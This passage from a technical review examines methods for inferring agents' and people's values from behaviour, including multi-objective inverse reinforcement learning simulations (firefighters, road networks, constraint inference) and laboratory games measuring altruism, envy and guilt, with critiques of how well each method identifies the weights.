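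Çelikok and colleagues solve this by letting the reward for an action depend on the agent's overall pattern of behaviour. They borrow the idea from mean-field games, which model large crowds where each member responds to the crowd's overall behaviour. Such a reward fits if the agent could not gain by behaving differently while the pattern is held fixed at the observed one. For the agent that maximises the product of its averages, the reward uses the weights y:x from the two-environment example. At (5, 5) these weights are equal, which makes (5, 5) the best choice in the first environment.

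The new set of rewards always includes the true one, but it also includes many others. The test uses only the reward's values at the observed pattern of behaviour, so in the first environment constant weights of 1:1 pass, and so does y:x. To rule out the constant weights, the observer would have to require one rule to fit both environments, because in the second 1:1 fails at (10, 5) and y:x succeeds. Çelikok and colleagues analyse one environment at a time. They also note that with only a limited sample of behaviour, it is difficult to prove that the estimated set of rewards is close to the true set without further assumptions.

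## Simulations in which the true values are known

Researchers can't directly observe a real person's tradeoff weights, so in studies of people they can test whether an inferred value structure predicts choices, but not whether it is correct. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the agent's values, has a program act on them, and gives the resulting behaviour to an inference method. Comparing the inferred values with the original ones shows whether the method recovered them.

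Researchers can judge a method by whether the inferred weights match the true ones, whether the inferred agent behaves like the true one, or whether it ranks new trajectories the same way. A method can meet one of these standards and fail another. Success also means less if the researchers gave the method a lot of information in advance.

### Groundings first, then weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who devised the two-route example, start from a list of named values. They first learn a grounding for each value, then infer how an agent weighs the values.

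To learn the groundings, a simulated judge compares pairs of trajectories on one value at a time and reports

y = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(A′)),

where A and A′ are the true scores of the two trajectories on that value. The formula is the one for softmax choice, but here y is an exact rating and involves no chance. A rating of 0.88 means that the first trajectory scores 2 units higher, because log(0.88/0.12) is about 2. A neural network then learns a score for each state and action so that the totals reproduce the ratings.

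The ratings are unusually informative because they give the size of every difference. This fixes the unit of each value dimension, without which the weights in the second step would mean little. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that human judges could instead score each trajectory on a simple scale, though this would be less exact. The researchers avoid learning groundings from demonstrations because an expert who always picks option a never shows whether b is better than c.

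In the second step, the algorithm starts from arbitrary weights and computes the best policy for them. It then compares how often this policy and the agent visit each state and take each action. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the agent's total on that value and the policy's total, raising the weight if the agent's total is higher.

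### A firefighter with two values

The first test simulates a firefighter in a burning building. It has 1,200 possible states, which describe conditions including the fire, the occupants, the equipment and the firefighter's health. The firefighter can take seven actions and has two values, professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives at all costs).

Suppose a healthy firefighter faces a high-intensity fire in an occupied building and knows little about the building. Evacuating people scores 0.4 on professionalism and 1 on proximity, while gathering information scores 1 on professionalism and −0.5 on proximity. With weights of 0.2 on professionalism and 0.8 on proximity, evacuation has an immediate reward of 0.88 and gathering information has −0.2. If the weights are swapped, the rewards are 0.52 and 0.7, so gathering information looks better.

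The learner received 10,000 rated pairs of trajectories for each value. For each of six sets of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.2, its groundings ranked at least 98.7 per cent of new random pairs in the same order as the true groundings did. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then simulated six firefighters, one with each set of weights. Each firefighter followed a softmax policy for 50 actions.

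The second step recovered every weight to within about 0.002. For example, the firefighter with weights of (0.8, 0.2) collected an average of 4.78 on professionalism and 3.05 on proximity. A learner that tried (0.4, 0.6) would collect about 4.53 and 3.28, so it would raise the first weight and lower the second. With the learned groundings, the final weights for this firefighter were (0.800, 0.201).

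The learner was likely to succeed here, because softmax choices show how much better one action is than another, and it used the same softmax procedure as the agents. The known groundings also removed most of the freedom to reshape the reward. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues computed each agent's visit frequencies directly from its true policy rather than from sampled trajectories, which amounts to giving the learner unlimited demonstrations.

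A rough calculation from their figures suggests that this helped considerably. Moving all the weight from one value to the other changes the average totals by about 0.6, while averages over 1,000 sampled trajectories vary by about 0.04 between runs. An observer with 1,000 trajectories could therefore easily get the weights wrong by several hundredths, which is many times the reported error.

### A road network with three values

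The second test uses a 714-segment part of the Shanghai road network. The simulated drivers value sustainability, comfort and efficiency, defined as the negatives of the fuel use, discomfort and travel time on each segment. The groundings were easy to learn because the learner received fuel, discomfort and time as separate inputs and only had to match each one to a value. The learner ranked every test pair correctly.

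Unlike the firefighters, these drivers always took the best route for their weights. In all ten runs, the inferred drivers' visits matched the true drivers' visits exactly, so both took the same routes from every starting point, apart from ties. Several of the inferred weights were still wrong.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights | New pairs ranked correctly |
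|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.409, 0.017, 0.574) | 98.1% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |

The driver in the first row cares twice as much about efficiency as about comfort and not at all about sustainability. The inferred weights for efficiency and comfort are nearly equal, and the inferred weight for sustainability is positive. The method estimated every zero weight as positive, because it doesn't allow negative weights and so can only err upwards from zero. Anyone who trusted the result would therefore think drivers held values they don't have.

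Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the errors to the correlation between sustainability and efficiency. Driving on fast roads often uses less fuel, so weight can move from one value to the other without changing the route. Most of the misplaced weight moved between these two values, which supports their explanation.

Correlation cannot fully explain this, though. In their cost table, a primary road takes much less time than a tertiary road of the same length but uses more fuel, so saving time sometimes conflicts with saving fuel. None of the three costs is a weighted sum of the other two across the six road types. If the drivers had made softmax errors with a known β, and the network had offered enough different detours, one could in principle have recovered all three weights from the drivers' exact visit frequencies.

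When choices are noise-free, a range of weights fits them, even if the values are uncorrelated. Once the routes match, the gap in every total is zero, so the algorithm stops at the first point it reaches in that range. Correlation widens the range in one direction, because few pairs of routes force the driver to trade fuel against time. Both causes were present in the road network, and neither had the same strength in the firefighter world, so comparing the two tests does not show how much each contributed. Adding softmax noise to the same drivers' choices on the same roads would help separate the two causes.

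Two of the simulated drivers show how wide the range can be. One, with weights (0, 0.33, 0.67), averaged −6.798 on sustainability, −8.991 on comfort and −4.819 on efficiency. The other, with equal weights, averaged −6.796, −8.993 and −4.819. They evidently took almost the same routes, although the first ignored sustainability and the second gave it the same weight as comfort and efficiency.

Comparisons of poor routes could reveal the difference. The weights inferred for the first driver ranked 5 per cent of random pairs wrongly, and the driver's judgement of any one of those pairs would rule out the weights.

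### Learning the values of a society

Differences between neighbouring sets of weights matter less to an observer describing a population rather than each of its members. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) sort agents into groups and give each group one set of weights. All groups share the same groundings.

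Each agent compares pairs of trajectories, saying which it prefers overall and which does better on each value. Unlike the exact ratings above, these answers show only which trajectory is better or that the two are equal. The algorithm assigns each agent to the group whose weights best predict its overall preferences, adjusts the groundings and weights to fit the answers, and repeats both steps. It gives priority to the groundings, so that a group's weights don't compensate for a mistaken idea of what a value means. It also favours solutions in which the groups clearly disagree.

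After this first stage, the algorithm learns a policy for each group and keeps asking randomly chosen agents about the trajectories it produces. The new questions matter because a reward that ranks the original trajectories well may be badly wrong about trajectories that nobody has compared.

The researchers simulated two societies. The first had 15 firefighters, with five sets of weights between them, in a smaller, 400-state version of the burning building. The second had 28 agents, with 14 sets of weights between them, who drove a car through a grid and cared about reaching the destination, comfort and pedestrian safety. One baseline used only the original comparisons. The other, PbMORL, learned a policy for every possible set of weights, and the researchers then assigned each agent to the best-fitting of several evenly spaced sets. The table gives the share of held-out comparisons that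 each method predicted correctly.

| Society and method | Overall preferences | Judgements on each value |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, original comparisons only | 91.5% | 86.0%, 85.8% |
| Firefighters, PbMORL | 92.2% | 86.3%, 92.0% |
| Firefighters, full method | 96.8% | 96.7%, 95.1% |
| Drivers, original comparisons only | 77.1% | 77.5%, 68.2%, 62.8% |
| Drivers, PbMORL | 89.0% | 88.4%, 75.0%, 64.9% |
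| Drivers, full method | 90.8% | 88.6%, 88.3%, 74.8% |

The first row omits a serious failure. A reward learned from the original comparisons predicted more than nine in ten of the firefighters' preferences, but the policies trained on it scored 0 on a measure of how good and how varied a set of policies is. The score was 40.5 for policies trained on the true rewards and 38.8 for the full method's groups. Training a policy to maximise a learned reward can lead to trajectories whose learned rewards are much too high, and random test pairs may contain few of these.

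The full method found four groups of firefighters in eight of the ten runs and the true five in the other two. Among the drivers, it found between four and six groups instead of 14. The undercount is partly deliberate, because the method is designed to favour a short description, but it means that the number of groups does not show how many sets of weights the society contains. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also found pairs of groups with different preferences that led to the same policy. The comparisons had separated these groups, but observing their best behaviour in that environment would not have.

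With the settings listed for the firefighters, the method asks each of 11 agents about 300 pairs of trajectories in each of 400 rounds. That makes about 1.3 million requests, each covering the overall preference and both values. Only simulated agents could answer this many, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications would need fewer. The simulated agents also agreed exactly on what each value meant, whereas real members of a society would agree only approximately.

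### Demonstrations from experts who disagree

If experts give demonstrations but no comparisons, a learner must decide how to combine the demonstrations. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) note that pooling conflicting experts can produce dominated policies. Suppose one driver always turns left towards a fast road and another always turns right towards a clean one. A learner that copies one of them at random at each junction may go back and forth, wasting both time and fuel. The paper's algorithm separates the experts' data where their actions conflict and pools it everywhere else. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) describes the same problem for a learner that has only two sets of demonstrations and mixes them in different proportions.

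These methods aim to produce good behaviour, and an agent can copy experts correctly without knowing their values. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) go further by learning a separate reward from each expert and using pairwise comparisons to decide how to trade the rewards off. Each dimension is one expert's total reward, so it may be a mixture of several values.

In *Learning from Diverse Experts*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for dimensions that the experts share. Their algorithm infers a vector of rewards for each expert and penalises differences between the vectors, so that the experts have nearly the same reward vector but differ in their weights. Some demonstrations are labelled with the expert's weights, and a second neural network estimates the weights for the rest.

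The two drivers from the earlier example show why labels and a shared vector help. Suppose an observer knows that their weights are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and has somehow inferred that the highway is worth −5.4 to the first and −4.5 to the second. If both drivers score the highway in the same way, then

2x + y = −5.4 and x + 2y = −4.5,

which gives x = −2.1 and y = −1.2, the true scores on efficiency and sustainability. Without the labels, the observer could not tell x and y from mixtures of the two. Without the shared vector, each driver could have different scores, and one equation per driver would not be enough to find them.

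Yang and colleagues report that their method performs nearly as well as the experts when every demonstration has a label, and that it remains competitive with other methods when labels are few or noisy. Good performance does not show that the method recovered the experts' rewards. However, the learner can also use the shared vector to compute a policy for weights that no expert had, and that policy will do well only if the inferred dimensions are roughly right or the new weights are close to the old ones.

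### Telling a ban from a dislike

Experts with different weights may still obey the same rules. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* infers both the weights and the rules from a mixed set of unlabelled demonstrations. In its simulation, two kinds of traveller cross a small grid of grass, rock, water and ordinary ground. One kind likes grass and the other rock, but neither may enter the water. Each kind contributes ten trajectories.

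The algorithm first estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each kind of traveller. It then updates each kind's weights by maximum entropy IRL, counting each trajectory in proportion to that probability. Finally, it bans the unvisited cell whose removal makes the observed trajectories most probable, and keeps banning cells until another ban would raise their probability too little.

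A ban makes the data more probable because the model no longer assigns probability to paths through the banned cell. Suppose there is only one kind of traveller and the model assigns 10 per cent of its probability to paths through an unvisited cell. Banning that cell divides the probability of every observed trajectory by 0.9, which raises its logarithm by about 0.105. The algorithm would accept the ban if its threshold were 0.05 but reject it if the threshold were 0.5, because meeting that threshold requires at least 39 per cent of the probability to lie on such paths.

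On a 5 by 5 grid, the mean squared error in the inferred bans was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single kind of expert. If every cell is either banned or open, an error of 0.027 means that about 0.7 of the 25 cells are wrong, and an error of 0.25 means that about six are.

Separating the two kinds of traveller contributed little to this improvement. With only one kind, the error averaged 0.0267 over 50 simulated data sets, against 0.0233 with two. Adding the second kind raised the average log-likelihood per trajectory from −203.73 to −203.70. The researchers found this rise statistically significant across the data sets, but it adds up to only about 0.66 over 20 trajectories. The observed trajectories are therefore about twice as probable with two kinds of traveller as with one, which is weak support for a model with four more weights and an extra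 proportion to estimate. An observer with a single data set could easily conclude that everyone had the same values. In the main experiment, the algorithm did not have to infer the number of kinds, because the researchers set this number to two.

The algorithm also marked as forbidden some open cells that the travellers had no reason to enter. A cell may go unvisited because a rule forbids it, because everyone dislikes it or because it is out of the way, and these explanations are hard to separate without trajectories that pass close by. More demonstrations reduced the share of open cells that the algorithm wrongly marked. With 20 demonstrations, this share rose only slightly as the grid grew from 25 cells to 100, but the number of wrongly marked cells rose much more because the grid was larger.

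The learned weights on water were negative for both kinds of traveller, as were the true weights. But once the algorithm has banned every water cell, no possible trajectory enters the water, and the data can no longer change the weight on water. The negative weight must come from earlier rounds, when a dislike of water was the algorithm's only way to explain why the trajectories stayed dry. Travellers who loved swimming but obeyed the ban would have produced the same kind of data.

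### Agents built to fit the model

In the firefighter world and the grid, the same softmax procedure was used both to generate the behaviour and to interpret it. The agents in the road network and the two societies also combined their values in a weighted sum, as the learning algorithm's model specifies. The simulations therefore test whether the data and the algorithm are good enough to recover the values when the model is right, and provide no evidence that people combine their values this way.

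A close match to an agent's behaviour does not confirm the model either. A method that matches visits could perfectly reproduce the behaviour of the product-maximising agent from the previous section in either of its two environments. Only the disagreement between the weights inferred in the two environments would show that the model was wrong.

Other errors can be detected in a single environment. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe drivers who usually prefer efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. Suppose half of such a driver's junctions are in the country and half in town, and each offers a choice between one more unit of efficiency and one more unit of sustainability. The driver picks efficiency 90 per cent of the time in the country and 10 per cent in town. The best single set of weights values the two equally, so it predicts that the driver will pick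 efficiency 50 per cent of the time everywhere. This prediction matches the driver's total efficiency and sustainability, but not the number of visits to each road. An observer can infer from the mismatch that the model is wrong, though a wrong map or a wrong model of the driver's mistakes could also produce a mismatch.

A harder simulation would generate behaviour from one kind of agent and fit a model of another, for instance by applying a method that assumes fixed weights to data from product-maximising or context-dependent drivers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose extending their model to nonlinear and context-dependent values. They have tried a related method on real single decisions, but have yet to run experiments with real sequences of decisions.

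## Laboratory games about whose payoff counts

The value dimensions discussed so far have mostly been qualities of an outcome, such as speed or fuel use. The bearers, the people whose welfare the agent cares about, are harder to infer because a single choice usually affects several people at once. In laboratory games, researchers decide exactly what each option gives each person, but their conclusions still depend on which payoffs they offer and which motives their model includes.

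### Weights on relations

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model an agent whose utility, or overall score, includes other people's welfare. If Rᵢ is the welfare of agent i, the agent's utility is

Uᵢ = w_self Rᵢ + (1 − w_self) Σⱼ αᵢⱼRⱼ,

where the sum runs over everyone else and αᵢⱼ is the weight that i puts on person j. Nobody could learn a separate weight for every person they might meet, so the model derives these weights from relations between people:

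αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ wₚfₚ(i, j).

Here fₚ(i, j) is 1 if relation p holds between i and j, and 0 otherwise. The relations are kinship, a shared group, direct reciprocity (as between friends who help each other), indirect reciprocity (belonging to the same cooperative community) and being another person. The term φᵢⱼ covers personal feelings such as love or hatred. The αs describe whom an agent values, and the ws what the agent values. Two people who put the same weight on kinship therefore value different people, their own siblings, for the same reason.

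Suppose Ana's weights are 0.5 on herself, 0.3 on kin, 0.1 on her group and 0.1 on all people, and she has no special feelings for anyone. The last column shows how much another person must gain before Ana will give up one unit of her own welfare.

| Person | Relations to Ana | α | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister in the same town | Kin, group, all people | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cousin abroad | Kin, all people | 0.4 | 2.5 |
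| Neighbour | Group, all people | 0.2 | 5 |
| Stranger abroad | All people | 0.1 | 10 |

An observer who has seen Ana deal only with her sister and with strangers can work out that kinship and group membership together add 0.4, but not how much each adds. Ana would treat her neighbour as well as her sister if the 0.4 came entirely from group membership, and like a stranger if it came entirely from kinship. The observer can separate the two weights only by watching her with someone who has just one of these relations to her, such as the neighbour or the cousin.

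Seeing her with both also tests whether the weights are additive. Her choices about the other three people imply that she will help the cousin for a gain of 2.5. If she helps only for a gain of 5, kinship may count for less outside the group (an interaction between the two relations), or she may just dislike this cousin. An observer who let φ take any value for every pair of people could explain all of Ana's favouritism without kinship or group, so to learn about relations, the observer must assume that strong personal feelings are rare.

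The model becomes recursive when agents value other people's utility, not just their welfare. If Ana values her sister's utility, and her sister values a friend, Ana will help the friend too. Her help does not show whether she values the friend directly or through her sister, unless the sister stops valuing the friend.

### Learning other people's weights

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues designed the model to explain how a child could learn such weights by watching adults, and other researchers later applied it to a survey of moral dilemmas. The learner assumes softmax choice and uses Bayes' rule, so a set of weights becomes more probable the better it predicts the observed choices. The inference is hierarchical, so the learner also estimates each group's average weights and assumes that members' weights vary around them. After watching a few members of a group, the learner can therefore guess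 how a new member will treat relatives or outsiders.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated population of 20 agents in two groups, where each agent had one relative. In some choices, an agent could give up some welfare so that another agent gained more. In others, the agent decided which of two other agents should benefit. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, mostly by its own relative and group. It knew who was related and who belonged to which group, but had to infer the reciprocal relations.

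The learner soon estimated the weights of its relative and its own group accurately, but its estimate for the other group remained very uncertain. It quickly identified the members of the cooperative community, but was slower and less accurate at finding pairs of agents who helped each other, because there were few such pairs. As in most of the earlier simulations, the agents followed the choice model that the learner assumed, so the test is no evidence that people's values have this form.

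Some behaviour is ambiguous even for this learner. An agent who is kind to a few members of the other group may be fairly impartial, or may strongly favour its own group but have a few friends outside it. To tell the difference, the learner would have to see how the agent treats outsiders who are not its friends.

### What a fixed sum hides

Economists often measure concern for strangers with the dictator game, in which one person, the chooser, decides what both players receive and the other player has no say. Let x be the chooser's payoff and y the recipient's. A common model of the chooser is

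U = sx + ay − e max(y − x, 0) − g max(x − y, 0),

where s is self-interest, a is altruism, e is envy (a dislike of being behind) and g is guilt (a dislike of being ahead). The last two names are conventional. "Guilt" in this sense does not require the chooser to believe that they have done anything wrong.

In the standard version, the chooser divides a fixed sum T, so y = T − x. When the chooser gets more than half, the utility becomes

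U = (s − a − 2g)x + (a + g)T.

The second term is the same for every division, so it has no effect on the choice. From these choices we can estimate only s − a − 2g, and only relative to the noise in them. The three choosers below have no envy, and s − a − 2g is 0.4 for each, so they behave identically when dividing a fixed sum, as long as they keep at least half. We can tell all three apart only with choices in which the total varies. Each pair of numbers gives the chooser's payoff, then the recipient's.

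| Chooser | s, a, g | (6, 2) or (6, 4) | (5, 5) or (5, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 1, 0.6, 0 | (6, 4) | (5, 7) |
| Averse to being ahead | 1, 0, 0.3 | (6, 4) | No preference |
| Selfish | 0.4, 0, 0 | No preference | No preference |

If the chooser gets less than half of a fixed sum, the data reveal s − a + 2e instead. These divisions distinguish the chooser with guilt from the other two, but not the altruistic chooser from the selfish one.

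Even if the payoffs vary freely, adding the same amount to s and g in this model and subtracting it from a and e changes no choice. For example, a chooser with s = 0.8, a = 0.4, e = 0.3 and g = 0.1 always makes the same choices as one with s = 1, a = 0.2, e = 0.1 and g = 0.3. The first is more envious than guilty and values their own payoff twice as much as the recipient's, while the second is more guilty than envious and values their own payoff five times as much. Both choosers put a total weight of 0.7 on their own payoff and 0.5 on the recipient's when ahead, and 1.1 and 0.1 when behind. Choices can identify these four totals up to scale, but not the separate values of s, a, e and g.

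### A wider range of games

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025, revised 2026) varied all the payoffs to separate these motives. Seventy-three undergraduates played online for course credit, in groups of four to eight. In each game, one player chose between two options and another predicted the choice, and the players alternated between these roles. Each option gave each player between 1 and 5 points, so there were 625 (5⁴) possible games. Each participant made about 120 choices and predictions, with eight seconds for each.

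Stanley and colleagues fitted 526 utility functions to the responses. They generated these by switching 17 features on or off, such as whether to include altruism, whether to separate envy from guilt, and whether sensitivity to a payoff changes with its size. The best-scoring function was

U(A) = s(x_A − x_B)^c₁ + a(y_A − y_B)^c₂ − e max(y_A − x_A, 0)^c₃ − g max(x_A − y_A, 0)^c₃,

where A and B are the two options. An exponent above 1 means that sensitivity grows more than in proportion to the difference, and one below 1 means that it grows less. The exponents help with identification, because the exact exchange between the four weights described above works only if all the exponents are 1.

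They ranked the functions by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The seven-parameter function scored at least 135 points better than simpler versions of it, and a gap of 10 is usually considered decisive. In a simulation where this function had generated the data, the same procedure correctly identified it when each simulated player had more than 76 games.

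However, their scores include a penalty for only seven parameters in total, although each participant had a separate set of seven. When all of these are counted, with about 94 responses per person, the published fits instead favour a three-parameter function with envy, guilt and a curve on the payoffs but no altruism. The Akaike information criterion, which has a milder penalty, favours a four-parameter function that does not distinguish envy from guilt. The simulation does not settle the matter, because it shows only that the procedure can find the complex function when it is true, not that it would reject that function when a simpler one is true.

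Stanley and colleagues also tested whether 60 games were enough to recover the parameters of simulated choosers. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the true and estimated parameters.

| Parameter | Choosers' average | Predictors' initial beliefs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, s | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Altruism, a | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Envy, e | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
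| Guilt, g | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Exponent on own payoff, c₁ | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.39 |
| Exponent on the other's payoff, c₂ | 1.34 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Exponent on inequality, c₃ | 1.38 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

Predictors correctly expected self-interest to dominate, but they expected more altruism and envy, and less guilt, than the choosers showed. Participants' own values did not correlate significantly with those they expected in others, so the results do not suggest that people simply projected their own motives onto their partners.

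### How much a stranger's payoff counts

Stanley and colleagues report that people weight their own payoff about nine times as much as a stranger's. This figure is the average of each person's ratio of the two weights, excluding anyone with a negative weight on either payoff. The exclusions they describe should leave at least 40 choosers, but the average covers only 30.

An average of ratios can be misleading because a few people with almost no altruism can inflate it. For the same 30 people, the weight on self-interest averaged 75.5 per cent of the sum of the two weights, equivalent to a ratio of about three to one. The ratio also depends on the stakes, because the exponents differ. With the average exponents, someone who weights their own payoff nine times as much as the other person's for a difference of one point weights it about 4.4 times as much for a difference of four points.

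Average altruism across all 73 choosers was 0.047, with a standard error of about 0.03, so it was not clearly different from zero. When Stanley and colleagues refitted the model to data simulated from their own estimates, the altruism estimates were too low by about 0.05, which is as large as the average. The data therefore show strong self-interest, but do not show precisely how much choosers valued a stranger's payoff relative to their own.

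A third of the choosers had a negative estimate for altruism, and about one in nine had a negative estimate for self-interest. Stanley and colleagues conclude that earlier studies underestimated how common spite is because their models could not represent it. But when average altruism is close to zero, estimation errors alone will push many estimates below zero. The recovery test overstates how reliable the estimates were for these participants, because it drew altruism evenly from −1 to 1, and the real estimates varied less than half as much. Mistakes under time pressure could also explain some of the apparent willingness to lose points.

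### Guilt, envy and older estimates

Guilt was stronger than envy for 68 per cent of choosers. In the best-known economic model of fairness, published in 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt assumed instead that envy is at least as strong as guilt. Their utility function includes envy and guilt but no separate altruism. In 2002, Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin used one weight on the other player's payoff when the chooser is ahead and another when the chooser is behind.

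To compare the results, we can scale the weights on the two payoffs to sum to 1. The figures for Fehr and Schmidt are averages over the distribution they proposed. The figures for Stanley and colleagues use the average weights, with every exponent set to 1. The payoff terms in their formula then count twice when we subtract one option's score from the other's.

| Source | Weight on the other's payoff when ahead | When behind |
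|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt | 0.32 | −0.85 |
| Charness and Rabin | About 0.4 | About 0 |
| Stanley and colleagues | About 0.24 | About 0.05 |

All three agree that people care more about the other player when they are ahead of that player, but they disagree, mainly, about what happens when people are behind. Fehr and Schmidt based their figures on the ultimatum game, in which the recipient, unlike in a dictator game, can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. People may reject a low offer because they are angry at the person who made it, and a model that includes only payoffs has to count this anger as envy.

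Stanley and colleagues checked whether guilt is stronger than envy with two simpler agents whose exponents were all 1. One had envy of 0.75 and guilt of 0.25, and the other had the reverse. The guilt-heavy agent fitted better when they assumed high self-interest and low altruism, and the envious one fitted better when they assumed the opposite. The linear model above already implies a pattern like this, because in that model the envious agent makes the same choices as a guilt-heavy one with 0.5 more self-interest and 0.5 less altruism. The check therefore provides no independent evidence that guilt is stronger. That conclusion depends on the curvature of the seven-parameter function, and two of its three exponents were the parameters that the recovery test estimated least well.

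The finding that people help more when they are ahead is better supported than any label for the motive behind it. Stanley and colleagues themselves suggest that "guilt" may be conditional altruism, a willingness to raise others to one's own level but no further.

### How people judge one another's values

Predictors in these games face the same inference problem as the researchers. Stanley and colleagues describe the predictors with a Utility Bayesian Model, in which a predictor starts with a probability distribution over the other player's weights. After each choice, the predictor multiplies the probability of every set of weights by the softmax probability of that choice under those weights. In 945 simulated pairings, the correlation between predictors' estimates of altruism and the true values reached 0.89 after 24 rounds.

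They then asked 83 people to predict the choices of four computer-controlled characters: a utilitarian who weighted both payoffs equally, a selfish one, a competitive one who wanted the other player to lose, and a masochistic one who wanted to lose. They compared their model with more than 15,000 alternatives in which a predictor considers only three to six types of person. Their model gave participants' predictions a typical probability of 74 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the best alternative and 50 per cent for guessing. A model that used only the latest choice did much worse, as did one with no learning.

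This suggests that participants judged the characters on a continuous scale, even though there were only four. It does not show that real people's values are spread out continuously. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk (2019) analysed people's own choices and found that three types described them well: strongly altruistic, moderately altruistic, and averse to being behind. Estimating separate weights for each person predicted new choices only slightly better. So a few types can summarise a population well even if individuals within a type differ, or if people do not think of one another in types.

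### Choosing for other people

When the chooser has no stake in the outcome, the choice depends only on how the chooser combines other people's interests. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people to choose one drink for two hotel guests, given how much each guest would enjoy each option. The table shows one of the 20 problems each participant saw.

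| Drink | Less happy guest | Happier guest | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | Equality |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | The worse-off guest |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | Total enjoyment |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | The happiest guest |

They used maximum entropy IRL to infer each person's weights on these four goals. In the basic version, concern for the worse-off guest had the largest weight for 83 per cent of the 36 participants. The results were similar when a robot served the drink, and did not depend much on whether the guests were friends or strangers. When participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which, the figure fell to 48 per cent, and total enjoyment mattered more. Other participants chose two or three drinks in a row for the same guests, and their choices best fitted the goal of helping whichever guest would be worse off overall.

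These goals overlap. For two people, the lower payoff equals half the total minus half the gap between them. Drink 2 has a total of 13 and a gap of 3, so the lower payoff is 5. If we measure inequality by this gap, someone who cares only about the worse-off guest makes the same choices as someone who puts equal weight on a high total and a small gap. Gates and colleagues instead measured equality by multiplying the guests' shares of the total, so their goals were not exactly interchangeable. Concern for the worse-off guest was still highly correlated with equality.

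The way they fitted the model may also have exaggerated how much people focused on a single goal. They scaled each goal so that the best drink scored 1, and required the weights to sum to 1. Under softmax choice, the model then cannot give any drink more than about a 48 per cent chance of being chosen. But in the basic version, the inferred weights correctly predicted 73 per cent of new choices by other participants, so people were much more consistent than the model allowed. The fitting procedure can partly make up for this by putting all the weight on the goal that separates the drinks most clearly. A weight of zero on total enjoyment therefore does not show that participants ignored it.

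### How weights on people change

In the experiments above, the researchers treat each person's weights as fixed, but people learn whose welfare to consider. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that learners copy the weights of people they value, such as a parent, and also adjust their weights to fit their own attachments. Someone who comes to love an outsider can make their weights consistent with that attachment by putting more weight on all people.

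One simulation began with a population that favoured relatives and its own group. When a quarter of each generation formed a new attachment to a randomly chosen agent, concern for outsiders dominated after three generations. When agents mostly became attached to those they already met often, this took about ten generations. Almost nothing changed when agents did not adjust their values to fit their attachments. Because these results follow from the simulation's learning rules, they show only how moral change could happen.

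Spiteri, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *A computational theory of learning moral weights*, propose that people learn how much weight to give others' welfare by reinforcement. If considering someone's welfare leads to a better outcome than expected, the weight on that person rises, and if the outcome is worse, it falls. Their simulated agents learned either in markets, which reward cooperation with strangers, or in settings that reward exploitation. The simulations reproduced two patterns that link markets with generosity, one in dictator-game offers across small-scale societies and the other in how often people returned lost letters across 188 Italian municipalities. Reinforcement could therefore produce these patterns, but so could other factors, such as laws or religion.

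Experiments by Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand give more direct evidence that experience affects generosity. According to the UCLA Initiative to Study Hate's *How Markets Teach Us to Care about Strangers*, participants became more generous in settings where cooperation paid off and more selfish where it did not, and these tendencies carried over to new people. Participants may have changed how much they valued others, or they may just have formed a habit. Varying how much the recipient gains could separate these explanations, because someone who values the recipient should give more readily when the gain is larger, while someone acting from habit has no reason to.

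People can also pick up a dislike of inequality from each other. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* reports that participants who learned another person's preferences about being ahead readily adopted them. A participant's measured guilt may therefore depend partly on whose choices they have recently seen.

### Reputation and norms

A player may also be generous in the hope of getting something back. If each point given to the recipient later earns the chooser k points on average, a chooser with altruism a and weight s on their own points behaves like one with altruism a + ks. In the experiment by Stanley and colleagues, participants met the same partners repeatedly and knew how likely they were to meet again. If we ignore the exponents, an expected return of just 7 points for every 100 given would explain the average altruism of 0.047 without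 any real concern for the other player.

The same reasoning applies to spite, because punishing a partner now may improve the partner's behaviour later. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that expectations of meeting again probably affected the choices. Comparing partners with different chances of meeting again would help to measure this effect, and a single anonymous game would largely remove it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead assume that agents do not plan for future benefits, and that the weights on reciprocity account for any advantage of helping. Their model therefore cannot distinguish helping a friend out of concern for the friend's welfare from helping in order to benefit later.

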